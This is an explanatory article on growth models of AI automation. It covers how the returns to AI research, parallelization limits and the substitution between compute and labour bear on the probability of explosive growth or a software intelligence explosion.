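# The probability of explosive growth in calibrated models of AI automation

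## What is a growth explosion, and what does a probability of one measure?

In the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), a growth explosion is a period in which output or technology grows far faster than ever before because machines have taken over much of the work that produces growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could start a chain of ever better successors.

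Economists and AI researchers have since built the idea into growth models, sets of equations for how quantities such as output, labour and technology change over time. They assign numbers, or ranges of numbers, to the uncertain parts and report how often growth explodes. The published percentages are hard to compare because they refer to different events, and because some are shares of simulation runs while others are a person's considered judgment.

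### How research feeds on itself

Most of these models share one equation, the idea production function, which relates the speed of technical progress to the research that goes into it. In the form that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use, up to a constant, it is

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·E^λ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In models of AI research, A usually stands for the quality of software, such as the useful work an AI system does per unit of computing power. E is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the researchers doubles the pace if λ = 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta)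 measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c·E^λ·A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises because the easy discoveries have already been made. Steady growth therefore needs a growing research workforce. In the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model, from which this equation derives, the workforce grows because the population does.

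AI could supply it instead. Suppose AI systems do all of the research on a fixed stock of hardware. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware runs twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting E = kA into the equation gives

dA/dt = c·k^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

and a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Everything now hangs on which exponent is larger. If λ exceeds β, each improvement raises the growth rate; if they are equal, growth stays constant; if β is larger, growth fades. Researchers usually state the condition through the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, with the threshold at r = 1. The same r counts how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far, which is why people can try to estimate it from the past.

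The step E = kA assumes more than it seems to. Ord points out that if A measures efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour, with more and more copies of equally able researchers, and leaves intelligence out. Chan and colleagues show that the algebra also works when better software yields more capable systems, provided that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

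*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses a toy case to show how a growing AI workforce can offset ideas becoming harder to find. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes a month and a half. If the pattern continues, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, and the whole infinite series fits into eight months. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but progress speeds up if that number grows by less than a factor of two and slows down if it grows by more.

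### One example with numbers

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of central estimates for three subfields of AI research, though those estimates are very uncertain. These values imply r of about 1.39 and a growth exponent λ − β of 0.39. If software starts growing at ln 2/4.5, or 0.154 per month, a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if it stayed constant, then in the equation's exact solution A becomes infinite after 1/(0.39 × 0.154) months, or about 16.7. The growth rate doubles by 8.3 months and reaches ten times its starting value at 15 months.

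The timing depends on what the 4.5 months measures. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through the same case in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They note that if 4.5 months is the doubling time at the initial growth rate, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, because growth speeds up from the first day. If 4.5 months is the length of the first doubling itself, the model reaches infinity at 19 months. Chan and colleagues use this second reading when they put the tenfold speed-up at about 17 months.

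Holding β at 1.01 and the starting pace at 0.154 per month, and changing only λ, gives very different futures:

| r | λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% as long | 15.5 months | after 16.7 months |
| 1.05 | 1.06 | 97% as long | 38 months | after 129 months |
| 1.00 | 1.01 | equally long | 45 months | never |
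| 0.90 | 0.91 | 107% as long | 65 months | never |

At r = 0.9, the growth rate has fallen by about 16% after a year and by half after ten doublings. Software still becomes a thousand times better, but this takes more than five years.

The threshold depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but the date of the singularity depends on their difference, so an estimate of r alone is not enough to date it. This matters because a λ of 1.40 is unusual. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas the standard model caps λ at 1. Halving both exponents, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at 1.39 but moves the singularity from 16.7 months to 33.3.

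Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects the infinity to happen. The usual reading is that the model stops describing the world before that date. Chan and colleagues give some reasons: certain problems have to be solved in sequence, hardware speed is limited, and r must eventually drop below 1 as software nears physical limits. Li and colleagues cite a cautionary precedent from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two millennia of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Ord claims only that such models can describe the world well for a long stretch before the endpoint, even if they are badly wrong about the endpoint itself.

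### Four events that go by one name

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), by Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, gives one of the definitions in current use: growth is explosive when world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This matches the threshold of 30% a year that Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and growth, used in 2021. Because output is compared with its earlier peak, a rebound after a disaster doesn't count. "Explosive growth" below always has this meaning.

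A second event is a finite-time singularity, a path on which a variable in a model becomes infinite at a finite date, as software does in the first two rows of the table. A third is sustained acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, says that a software intelligence explosion occurs if, with hardware and human staff fixed, progress keeps raising its own growth rate however far technology advances. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, also use "explosive" in this sense, to mean growth faster than exponential, with no 30% threshold. Chan and colleagues describe a fourth event, a dramatic speed-up that packs years of AI progress into months or less. Some simulations define this numerically, for example as several years of progress within one year.

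A singularity and sustained acceleration always occur together in the basic equation and in Tadepalli's model. Ord shows that this is partly an artifact of the algebraic form. If progress follows dA/dt = A·log A, growth accelerates forever, but A is finite at every date.

His more practical argument concerns the time each round of the loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. If that time has any fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before a given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so no singularity can occur, however large the gains per round. Li and colleagues prove the same for a version of the equation with a fixed delay. The objection matters in practice because training runs can take three months or more today. But it doesn't rule out very fast acceleration, which a forecast that counts only singularities would miss.

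The other events don't always occur together either. In the row with r = 1.05, growth reaches a singularity, but only after almost eleven years. The first twelve months produce about 12.6 months' worth of progress at the old pace, which is too little to call an explosion.

Forethought describes the opposite case, with r = 0.7 and a first doubling that takes only a month because a huge automated workforce has just come into service. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows from the start, so there is no sustained acceleration and no singularity. Yet software improves about thirtyfold in ten months, which would have taken two and a half years at the six months per doubling that Forethought estimated for the period before automation.

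Rapid software progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for rapid growth in economic output. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy with no technological progress, in which investment simply builds more AI workers. If an AI that replaces a human worker costs $15,000, a saving rate of around 20% is enough for steady growth of 30% a year. That rate is at the threshold of explosive growth, but it involves no acceleration or singularity. Trammell and Korinek, who review the macroeconomics of full automation, find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while automating research alone may not. The 16.7-month path above doesn't include factories, shops or power stations, so it doesn't show how fast the world economy would grow during that time.

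### From a model to a share of draws

Calibrating a model means choosing values for its parameters so that it agrees with measured data. In Tadepalli's exercise, one condition for an explosion is that efficiency returns, the counterpart of r, exceed 1. These returns equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. The baseline rates are 0.92 and 0.86 log points a year (0.69 is a doubling), which gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold.

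The sources disagree about both numbers. An input distribution replaces a single number with a range and assigns a plausibility to each value in it. Tadepalli lets efficiency growth run from 0.42 to 2.02. With staff growth at its baseline, the ends of that range give returns of about 0.5, clearly below the threshold for a growth explosion, and 2.3, far above it.

A Monte Carlo simulation handles many such inputs at once. The computer draws a random value for each input from its distribution, solves the model, records whether the event occurred, and repeats the process. Tadepalli drew six inputs 200,000 times and found a software intelligence explosion in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli drew each input independently, on the grounds that the estimates come from unrelated data. If high values of one input actually tend to occur with high values of another, the share would be different.

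Such a simulation can also show which input the outcome depends on most. An input's first-order Sobol index is the proportion by which the outcome's variance falls, on average, when that input is fixed and the others still vary. The average is taken over all the values the input might take. For a yes-or-no event, the variance is largest when the two outcomes are equally common.

Tadepalli finds that knowing efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether growth explodes. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth explode, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs, so removing it requires knowing all six. These indices depend on the input ranges, so an input that strongly affects the outcome can still have an index near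 zero if the modeller gives it a narrow range.

### Shares, credences and conditions

Tadepalli rejects reading 49% as a roughly even chance, because the input distributions were chosen to span the published evidence and the data come from past rather than current AI development. A share of draws is a probability only for a reader who believes both the distributions and the model. The model is harder to believe, because every draw shares its omissions. For example, Tadepalli's equations leave out the computing power that experiments and training runs use, so if a shortage of it would stop an explosion, none of the 200,000 draws reflects that.

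Omissions and narrow ranges can also bias results the other way. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is another simulation exercise. In its online discussion, one author conceded that real uncertainty about how far software can improve is much wider than the range in the paper's Monte Carlo runs. He agreed that a wider range would put more weight on very dramatic outcomes.

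A credence is a person's degree of belief after weighing the models and what the models leave out. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even, but warn against high confidence in that figure. It reflects their judgement of a dozen arguments, including regulation, and is not the output of a simulation.

In 2021, Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30%, conditional on the development of sufficiently advanced AI. The 50% estimate already includes the chance that automation never comes, so the two views are much further apart than the figures suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such AI this century is 60%, and that explosive growth will not happen without it. Davidson's estimate then becomes 18% overall, while the 50% estimate implies a probability of about 83% once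 the AI exists.

Similarly, the condition r > 1 describes what happens after AI has taken over all the research, so a probability that r exceeds 1 is conditional on full automation and is not an estimate of when, or whether, full automation will happen. Tadepalli's share is an exception, because in that model AI never automates research completely and what matters is how fast the human part shrinks.

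Some results describe a single path with chosen inputs and have no probability attached. For example, Davidson and colleagues report that fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The six-year figure does not estimate the same quantity as a 49% share of draws or an even-odds credence.

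## How well are the returns to AI research known?

Fully automated research speeds itself up only if the returns to research, r, are above 1. Nobody can observe r for automated research yet, so economists infer it from past research done by people.

The usual method, which Tadepalli also follows, is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, derive this from the idea production function. For its growth rate, c·E^λ·A^(−β), to stay constant, the fall in A^(−β) must exactly offset the rise in E^λ. If g_A and g_E are the growth rates of software and research effort, this means

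β·g_A = λ·g_E, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

The naive method estimates r, the returns to research, by dividing the growth rate of productivity by the growth rate of research input. It is recommended only for rough estimates. In the US economy, productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014 and research input grew by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27.

For AI, Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This equals growth of 1.04 log points a year, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.66. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put the growth of OpenAI's staff at 0.85 log points a year, or about 2.3-fold. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives an r of 1.22, with a range of 0.70 to 1.96 from the uncertainty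 about efficiency alone. The two growth rates also cover different periods, since the staff figure describes the years after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

### When the ratio misleads

The derivation requires growth to have been steady for long enough that software has settled into its long-run pace, and AI companies haven't grown that steadily. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and growth in research effort suddenly doubles from 0.425 to 0.85 log points a year. Software takes several years to catch up, so dividing the average growth rates for the first three years gives 0.76. With both exponents at 0.5, software adjusts more slowly and the result is 0.65. Erdil and colleagues warn that the naive method can go wrong in this way when λ is small. The estimate of r is too low after a recent hiring boom and too high after a recent slowdown.

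The method also treats λ and β as constants, so a doubling of research yields the same number of software doublings early and late. Forethought gives a reason to think the historical ratio overstates what research would achieve on fixed hardware. Computing power grew throughout the period, so researchers could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale, and with fixed hardware there are no new scales. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains when there is a lot of computing power for training and fairly small ones when there is little.

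It is also unclear whether anyone has measured the right input. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in their 2020 study, which found that ideas are getting harder to find across many fields. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team gave up because the relevant research ranged from electric generators to LEDs, and they did not know how to add it all up. AI research is hard to count for the same reason, and the choice of what to count affects the result. A narrow count of the people working on one kind of system usually grows faster than a broad count, because it starts from a lower base, and faster input growth gives a lower estimate of r.

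Research output is also hard to measure. Existing estimates for AI mostly use training efficiency, the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of performance. But the size of an automated workforce depends on how much computing power a trained system needs to run, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research has similar returns for training and running efficiency. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools for the model to use, which would raise r if counted.

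### The published estimates

| Source | Field | Research input | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | Work on chess software | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Forethought | Several fields of software | Various | none | 1–4 (judgment) |
| Forethought, hardware fixed | Several fields of software | Various | none | 0.5–2 (judgment) |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* | Computer vision | Not comparable | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
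| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Papers | above 1 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Staff and compute at OpenAI | 0.96 | none given |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The chess estimate covers Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024, so it is weak evidence about the language models that might automate research. But it has the best output data in the table. Stockfish's many versions have ratings on the Elo scale of playing strength, which Erdil and colleagues convert into efficiency at about 99 points per doubling. They can therefore follow progress from version to version, including a jump in 2020 when the program adopted neural networks, whereas the AI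 fields have only an average growth rate. The best-measured field also has the lowest r, which is a little uncomfortable, though one case proves nothing. Tadepalli calculated the chess estimate's interval from a reported standard error of 0.15.

Forethought's range of 1 to 4 comes from a paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who used their judgment to weigh many pieces of evidence. They start from Epoch AI's central estimates of 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems (a type of logic puzzle). For algorithms in general, they divide a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives 4. They advise particular caution about this last estimate. They then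 suggest that improvements made after training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities plausibly by another factor of two.

Those multipliers and the cut to 0.5–2 for fixed hardware are guesses. The multipliers are as large as the differences between the measured estimates, so much of the range reflects judgment about what the data leave out.

Ho and Whitfill estimate r statistically rather than by simple division. They start with a deliberately wide range of plausible parameter values (a vague prior), then update it using the number of papers published each year in a field and an estimate of how fast the field's software improved. Their interval for language models is the only one in the table that lies entirely above 1. The computer vision estimates are a bit above 1, but they shouldn't count as independent evidence because they use closely related methods and probably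 much of the same data.

### What counts as research?

Ho and Whitfill's two figures for language models differ by a factor of two and fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Much of the gap seems to come from different definitions of research.

The first count, papers, is a stand-in for researchers that gives more weight to those who publish more. (Chan and colleagues describe it as a count of unique authors, but Ho and Whitfill write in their appendix that it counts papers.) The count misses people who train models without publishing, including many at AI companies. It also misses work borrowed from other fields. For example, language models commonly use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

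The second count tries to measure what an AI company puts into research. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's computing power grew at 1.3 log points a year, or about 3.7-fold, while staff grew at 0.85. To combine the two, they need to know how much each contributes. They rely on a textbook result that in competitive markets an input's share of spending equals its effect on output in percentage terms. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries implies a compute share of 59%, and adjustments for equity pay and non-research staff raise it to about 75%. They settle on 0.67. Total research input then grew at

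0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year

Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, or 1.1 log points. Dividing that by staff growth alone gives an r of 1.29, and dividing it by the combined figure gives 0.96. Using the combined figure instead of Tadepalli's staff growth would lower that paper's baseline from 1.07 to 0.80.

The drop from 1.29 to 0.96 is only part of the difference. In a software intelligence explosion the hardware stays fixed, so AI can multiply the labour part of research but not the compute part. If a 1% increase in labour always adds 0.33% to research input, the 0.96 must be multiplied by 0.33, which gives about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment to all their central estimates, and all of them fall below 1, even the 1.89, which becomes 0.63. For the adjusted company-based figure to reach 1, software efficiency would have to improve about 33-fold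 a year instead of threefold.

The two corrections are easy to confuse. Chan and colleagues define r for increases in labour alone, with computing power roughly constant, and rightly say that this makes it lower than an r for all inputs together. But dividing past progress by past staff growth doesn't measure their r, because it attributes all the progress to staff when computing power was growing too. In Ho and Whitfill's formula, computing power accounts for about three quarters of the growth in research input.

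Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed hardware can run more experiments. Forethought uses this point to defend the higher figures, but it was also true in the past. If efficiency gains count as extra experimental compute, past research input grew at about 1.89 log points a year instead of 1.15, and r comes out at 0.58, which is too low for an explosion in this formula. An explosion would require something new, such as a much better ability to predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

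The formula itself may be wrong, since it assumes a fixed value for how easily labour can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily it can, using data on four AI companies, and got opposite answers from two specifications.

Correcting other errors in the denominator would raise r. OpenAI's researchers draw on academic work, and both staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If the total research behind language models grew half as fast as OpenAI's, the estimate of 0.96 would become 1.9. Ho and Whitfill lean towards a higher r for this reason, but they add that ideas from outside the big companies may matter less because they often go untested at the largest scale.

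### Why more of the same data won't settle it

Most of these disputes arise because staff, computing power and efficiency in AI have all risen together. Statistics can separate the effects of two inputs only if the inputs sometimes vary independently.

Erdil and colleagues had 67 years of American productivity data, but productivity and research input moved so closely together (a correlation of 0.974) that the data held only about as much information for estimating λ and β separately as three independent observations would. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six of the fits gave a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress. They concluded that the data offer only weak evidence that measured research affected productivity at all, so most people's belief that it did has to rest on other grounds.

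The ratio r can be estimated more reliably than the exponents λ and β separately. Assuming that λ was positive gave an r of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.056. This helps in judging whether growth accelerates, but not when, because the timing depends on λ − β. In AI, with only one average growth rate per field, the data provide little information about either exponent separately, which is how central estimates of λ can come out at 1.40. Ho and Whitfill call values of λ above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio can still be estimated reasonably well. A forecast of 16.7 months therefore has weaker support than the r of 1.39 that goes with it.

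They argue that experiments are now a better use of effort than more theory or analysis of messy historical data, because an experimenter can vary one input while holding the others fixed. They suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much software progress each group makes. They also propose testing whether algorithms discovered in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones, and measuring how much past progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. If most of it came from data, they would put lower odds on an explosion, though AI systems might also learn to produce better data.

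The random budgets look most valuable, because the treatment of compute alone moves the company-based estimate from 1.29 to 0.32. A university could run a small version, but it might not be able to run a convincing one, because progress at the frontier may depend on experiments that cost as much as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will solve the problem. Chan and colleagues make a less ambitious proposal that would still help, which is for companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. At present, Ho and Whitfill have to infer the compute share from one company's budget for one year.

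### Would automated researchers have the same returns?

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only human researchers, whose numbers at most roughly double each year. Automation could add millions of researchers almost at once. In the basic equation with a constant λ, there is no limit to how much extra researchers can speed up progress, and enough of them could improve software a thousandfold in five minutes.

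*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its output. A factory with twice the inputs can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can split the problem into different tasks, run them side by side and combine the results. Some work also has to happen in order. For example, some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and more chips don't shorten that wait.

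Trammell therefore adds a second quantity, parallelization technology, which is the tools and methods that let many researchers work usefully at once, such as systems for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them. This means λ in the basic equation is no longer constant. It may be well above zero while researchers are scarce, as they have been historically, and then fall towards zero once there are more researchers than the available methods can absorb.

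In a simplified version, the number of researchers who can work usefully at once rises in proportion to A^p, and this limit binds from the start. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λp−β) instead of A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if p is greater than 1/r. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, that threshold is 0.72. If p is 1 or more, the limit doesn't matter and the singularity still comes after 16.7 months. It comes after 59 months if p is 0.8, and never if p is 0.7.

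Trammell reaches the same three possible outcomes: an unchanged explosion, a slower one, or faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating. Evidence that r, the returns to AI research, is below 1 is therefore more conclusive than evidence that it is above 1. If r is below 1, there is no explosion on fixed inputs in this model either. If r is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly parallelization improves, which hardly anyone has studied.

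Automated researchers may start with an advantage because they can share code, experiment logs and even their entire memory without years of training. Trammell therefore expects that switching from people to machines could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed time. This would show the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work and λ collapses. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how fast that point moves. The fixed time needs to be short because the remaining improvements get harder to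 find over a long project, an effect measured by β rather than λ.

Better researchers may matter more than additional ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. If a modest gain in ability is worth many extra copies, research effort rises faster than efficiency alone would imply, and the effective r is higher. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so r would be lower if intelligence were the output. There is very little data on how ability translates into research output, and neither effect has been reliably estimated.

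The last extrapolation is to software far better than any that exists today. Physical limits must eventually pull r down, but Forethought sees no reason for those limits to lie just above the first systems that can automate AI research. Humans are probably not the most intelligent things possible, and such systems will most likely train on far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which suggests that they could be made more efficient. Forethought adds that r will have fallen less by the time automation arrives if it arrives sooner.

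A simulation that keeps r at 1.39 for ten doublings assumes a thousandfold improvement with no decline in returns. At 8 months per doubling, the training efficiency of language models doubled about sixteen times between 2012 and 2023, so ten more doublings would not be outlandish. But computing power was also growing throughout that period.

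## What does the elasticity of substitution decide?

Automated workers and researchers can raise output only as far as their other inputs allow. A thousand extra programmers achieve little if they all have to wait for the same computers. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of machines, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more machines per worker. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, such as one driver per lorry.

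Most growth models of AI use a formula that keeps σ the same whatever the mix of inputs, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For a physical input K, such as computing power, and labour L, it is

F = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) is K's share of total spending today, if K and L are both measured as multiples of their present amounts.

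Suppose AI makes labour unlimited while K stays at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Only the K term remains, and output can never exceed γ^(1/ρ). If σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and output grows without limit along with L^ρ. At exactly 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas function, which has no ceiling either. With equal weights on the two inputs, output rises by these factors:

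| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 96 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| No limit | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The highest and lowest results differ by only about 30% with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 1,800 with a million times the labour. Whether σ is just above or just below 1 therefore has little effect on how an explosion begins, but it determines how far the explosion can go.

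### The ceiling at 90% automation

The same formula can combine tasks instead of inputs. Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, AI can do 90% of them, and AI labour is unlimited. All the human workers move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people as before. If σ is below 1, the automated tasks drop out of the formula, just as unlimited labour did above, and total output compared with an economy without AI is

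(0.1 × 10^ρ)^(1/ρ) = 10^(1/(1−σ))

When a share α of tasks is automated, the ceiling is (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Tadepalli proves this for the tasks that make up AI research. If workers whose tasks are automated stay in those tasks with nothing useful to do, the ceiling at 90% automation is one-tenth as high.

| σ between tasks | Ceiling if workers move | Ceiling if workers stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
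| 0.17 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.61 | 366 | 37 |

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, lets users choose between these two assumptions about workers. Its ceiling applies to the combined output of labour tasks, but total output also depends on buildings and equipment. With GATE's default weight of 0.35 on capital, a 366-fold rise in task output would raise total output only 46-fold if the capital stock didn't grow.

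Output gets close to its ceiling only with a lot of AI labour. At σ = 0.5, with 90% of tasks automated, 100 AI workers for every person raise output 55-fold, and 1,000 raise it 93-fold. More AI labour cannot raise it past 100-fold unless AI can also do more of the tasks.

If a one-time hundredfold gain arrived gradually, the economy could grow by 30% a year, which is explosive by Epoch's definition, for more than 17 years before the unautomated tasks halted growth. Erdil and Besiroglu list this kind of surge, possibly temporary, as one of three routes to explosive growth. For growth to continue, the automated share has to keep rising. At σ = 0.5, 99% automation raises the maximum gain to 10,000-fold, and full automation removes the limit. Models in which the share keeps rising can therefore produce sustained acceleration even with σ below 1.

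In research, the ceiling applies to research effort and therefore to the speed of progress. Suppose effort jumps 100-fold and then stays there. The growth rate of software, c·E^λ·A^(−β), jumps by a factor of 100^λ, then falls as ideas get harder to find. It returns to its old level once software is 100^r times better. With λ and β both 1 and the starting pace of 0.154 a month from the earlier example, software would become 100 times better in 6.4 months, compared with 30 months at the old pace. As in Forethought's case with r = 0.7, progress is very fast but does not keep accelerating.

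### Can researchers replace experiments?

Even if AI does all the thinking in AI research, computing power for experiments may remain scarce. In the model that Whitfill and Wu use, research effort is a CES function of research compute and labour, where labour means people plus as many AI researchers as the company's other computing power can run. Better software increases the number of AI researchers, while research compute stays fixed. They define an explosion as growth in software quality that keeps getting faster without limit. In terms of λ and β, the conditions are:

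| σ between compute and labour | An explosion requires |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 |
| Equal to 1 | (1−γ)λ > β, or r > 1/(1−γ) if β is positive |
| Above 1 | λ > β, or r > 1 if β is positive |

If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, compute doesn't hold progress back in the long run, and the usual threshold for r applies.

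At σ = 1, the threshold for r depends on compute's weight. With Ho and Whitfill's compute share of 0.67, r would have to exceed 3. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also assumes σ = 1, but for research across the whole economy. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of research spending in US National Science Foundation data. With that weight, r would only have to exceed 1.43.

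Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded when compute became cheaper relative to staff. In their model, a company that minimises its costs raises its research compute per employee by σ% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and allowed for lasting differences between the companies.

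Much of the data is guesswork. Headcounts include staff who do no research. Wages come from the financial accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI for some years, and from job postings and salary websites for the rest. The research compute figures are the weakest. A news report put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at a third of its spending on training compute, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year.

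With total research compute as the input, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute had become much cheaper relative to labour, and companies had bought so much more of it that labour's share of spending fell, as happens when two inputs substitute easily for each other.

Their other version assumes that experiments must grow with the largest models to be useful. The input is then the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can afford, which is research compute divided by the compute used for training. Training runs had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Labour's share of spending fell as labour became relatively cheaper, which suggests that labour and experiments are hard to substitute for each other. The estimated σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is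 statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

The same data therefore support either a software explosion that compute can't stop or one that compute stops early, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways (standard errors in brackets):

| Data or method | σ, total research compute | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
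|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate wage changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That holds for frontier-scale experiments, but with the different compute prices the estimate for total compute drops from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also less than one standard error from 1.

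### Problems with both estimates

The version with total compute leaves out model size. Adding training compute to the regression makes the estimated effect of prices disappear. Whitfill and Wu note that the effect shouldn't change if leaving out model size were correct.

This test is weaker than it looks because research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Once the regression holds training compute fixed, only headcount can respond to prices. Errors in the compute figures then tend to push the estimate towards zero, the same result that a lack of substitution would produce.

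The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the version with frontier-scale experiments. It implies that every company could run the same number of these experiments every year, so the data contain no case of a company running more experiments with fewer researchers, or the reverse. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much.

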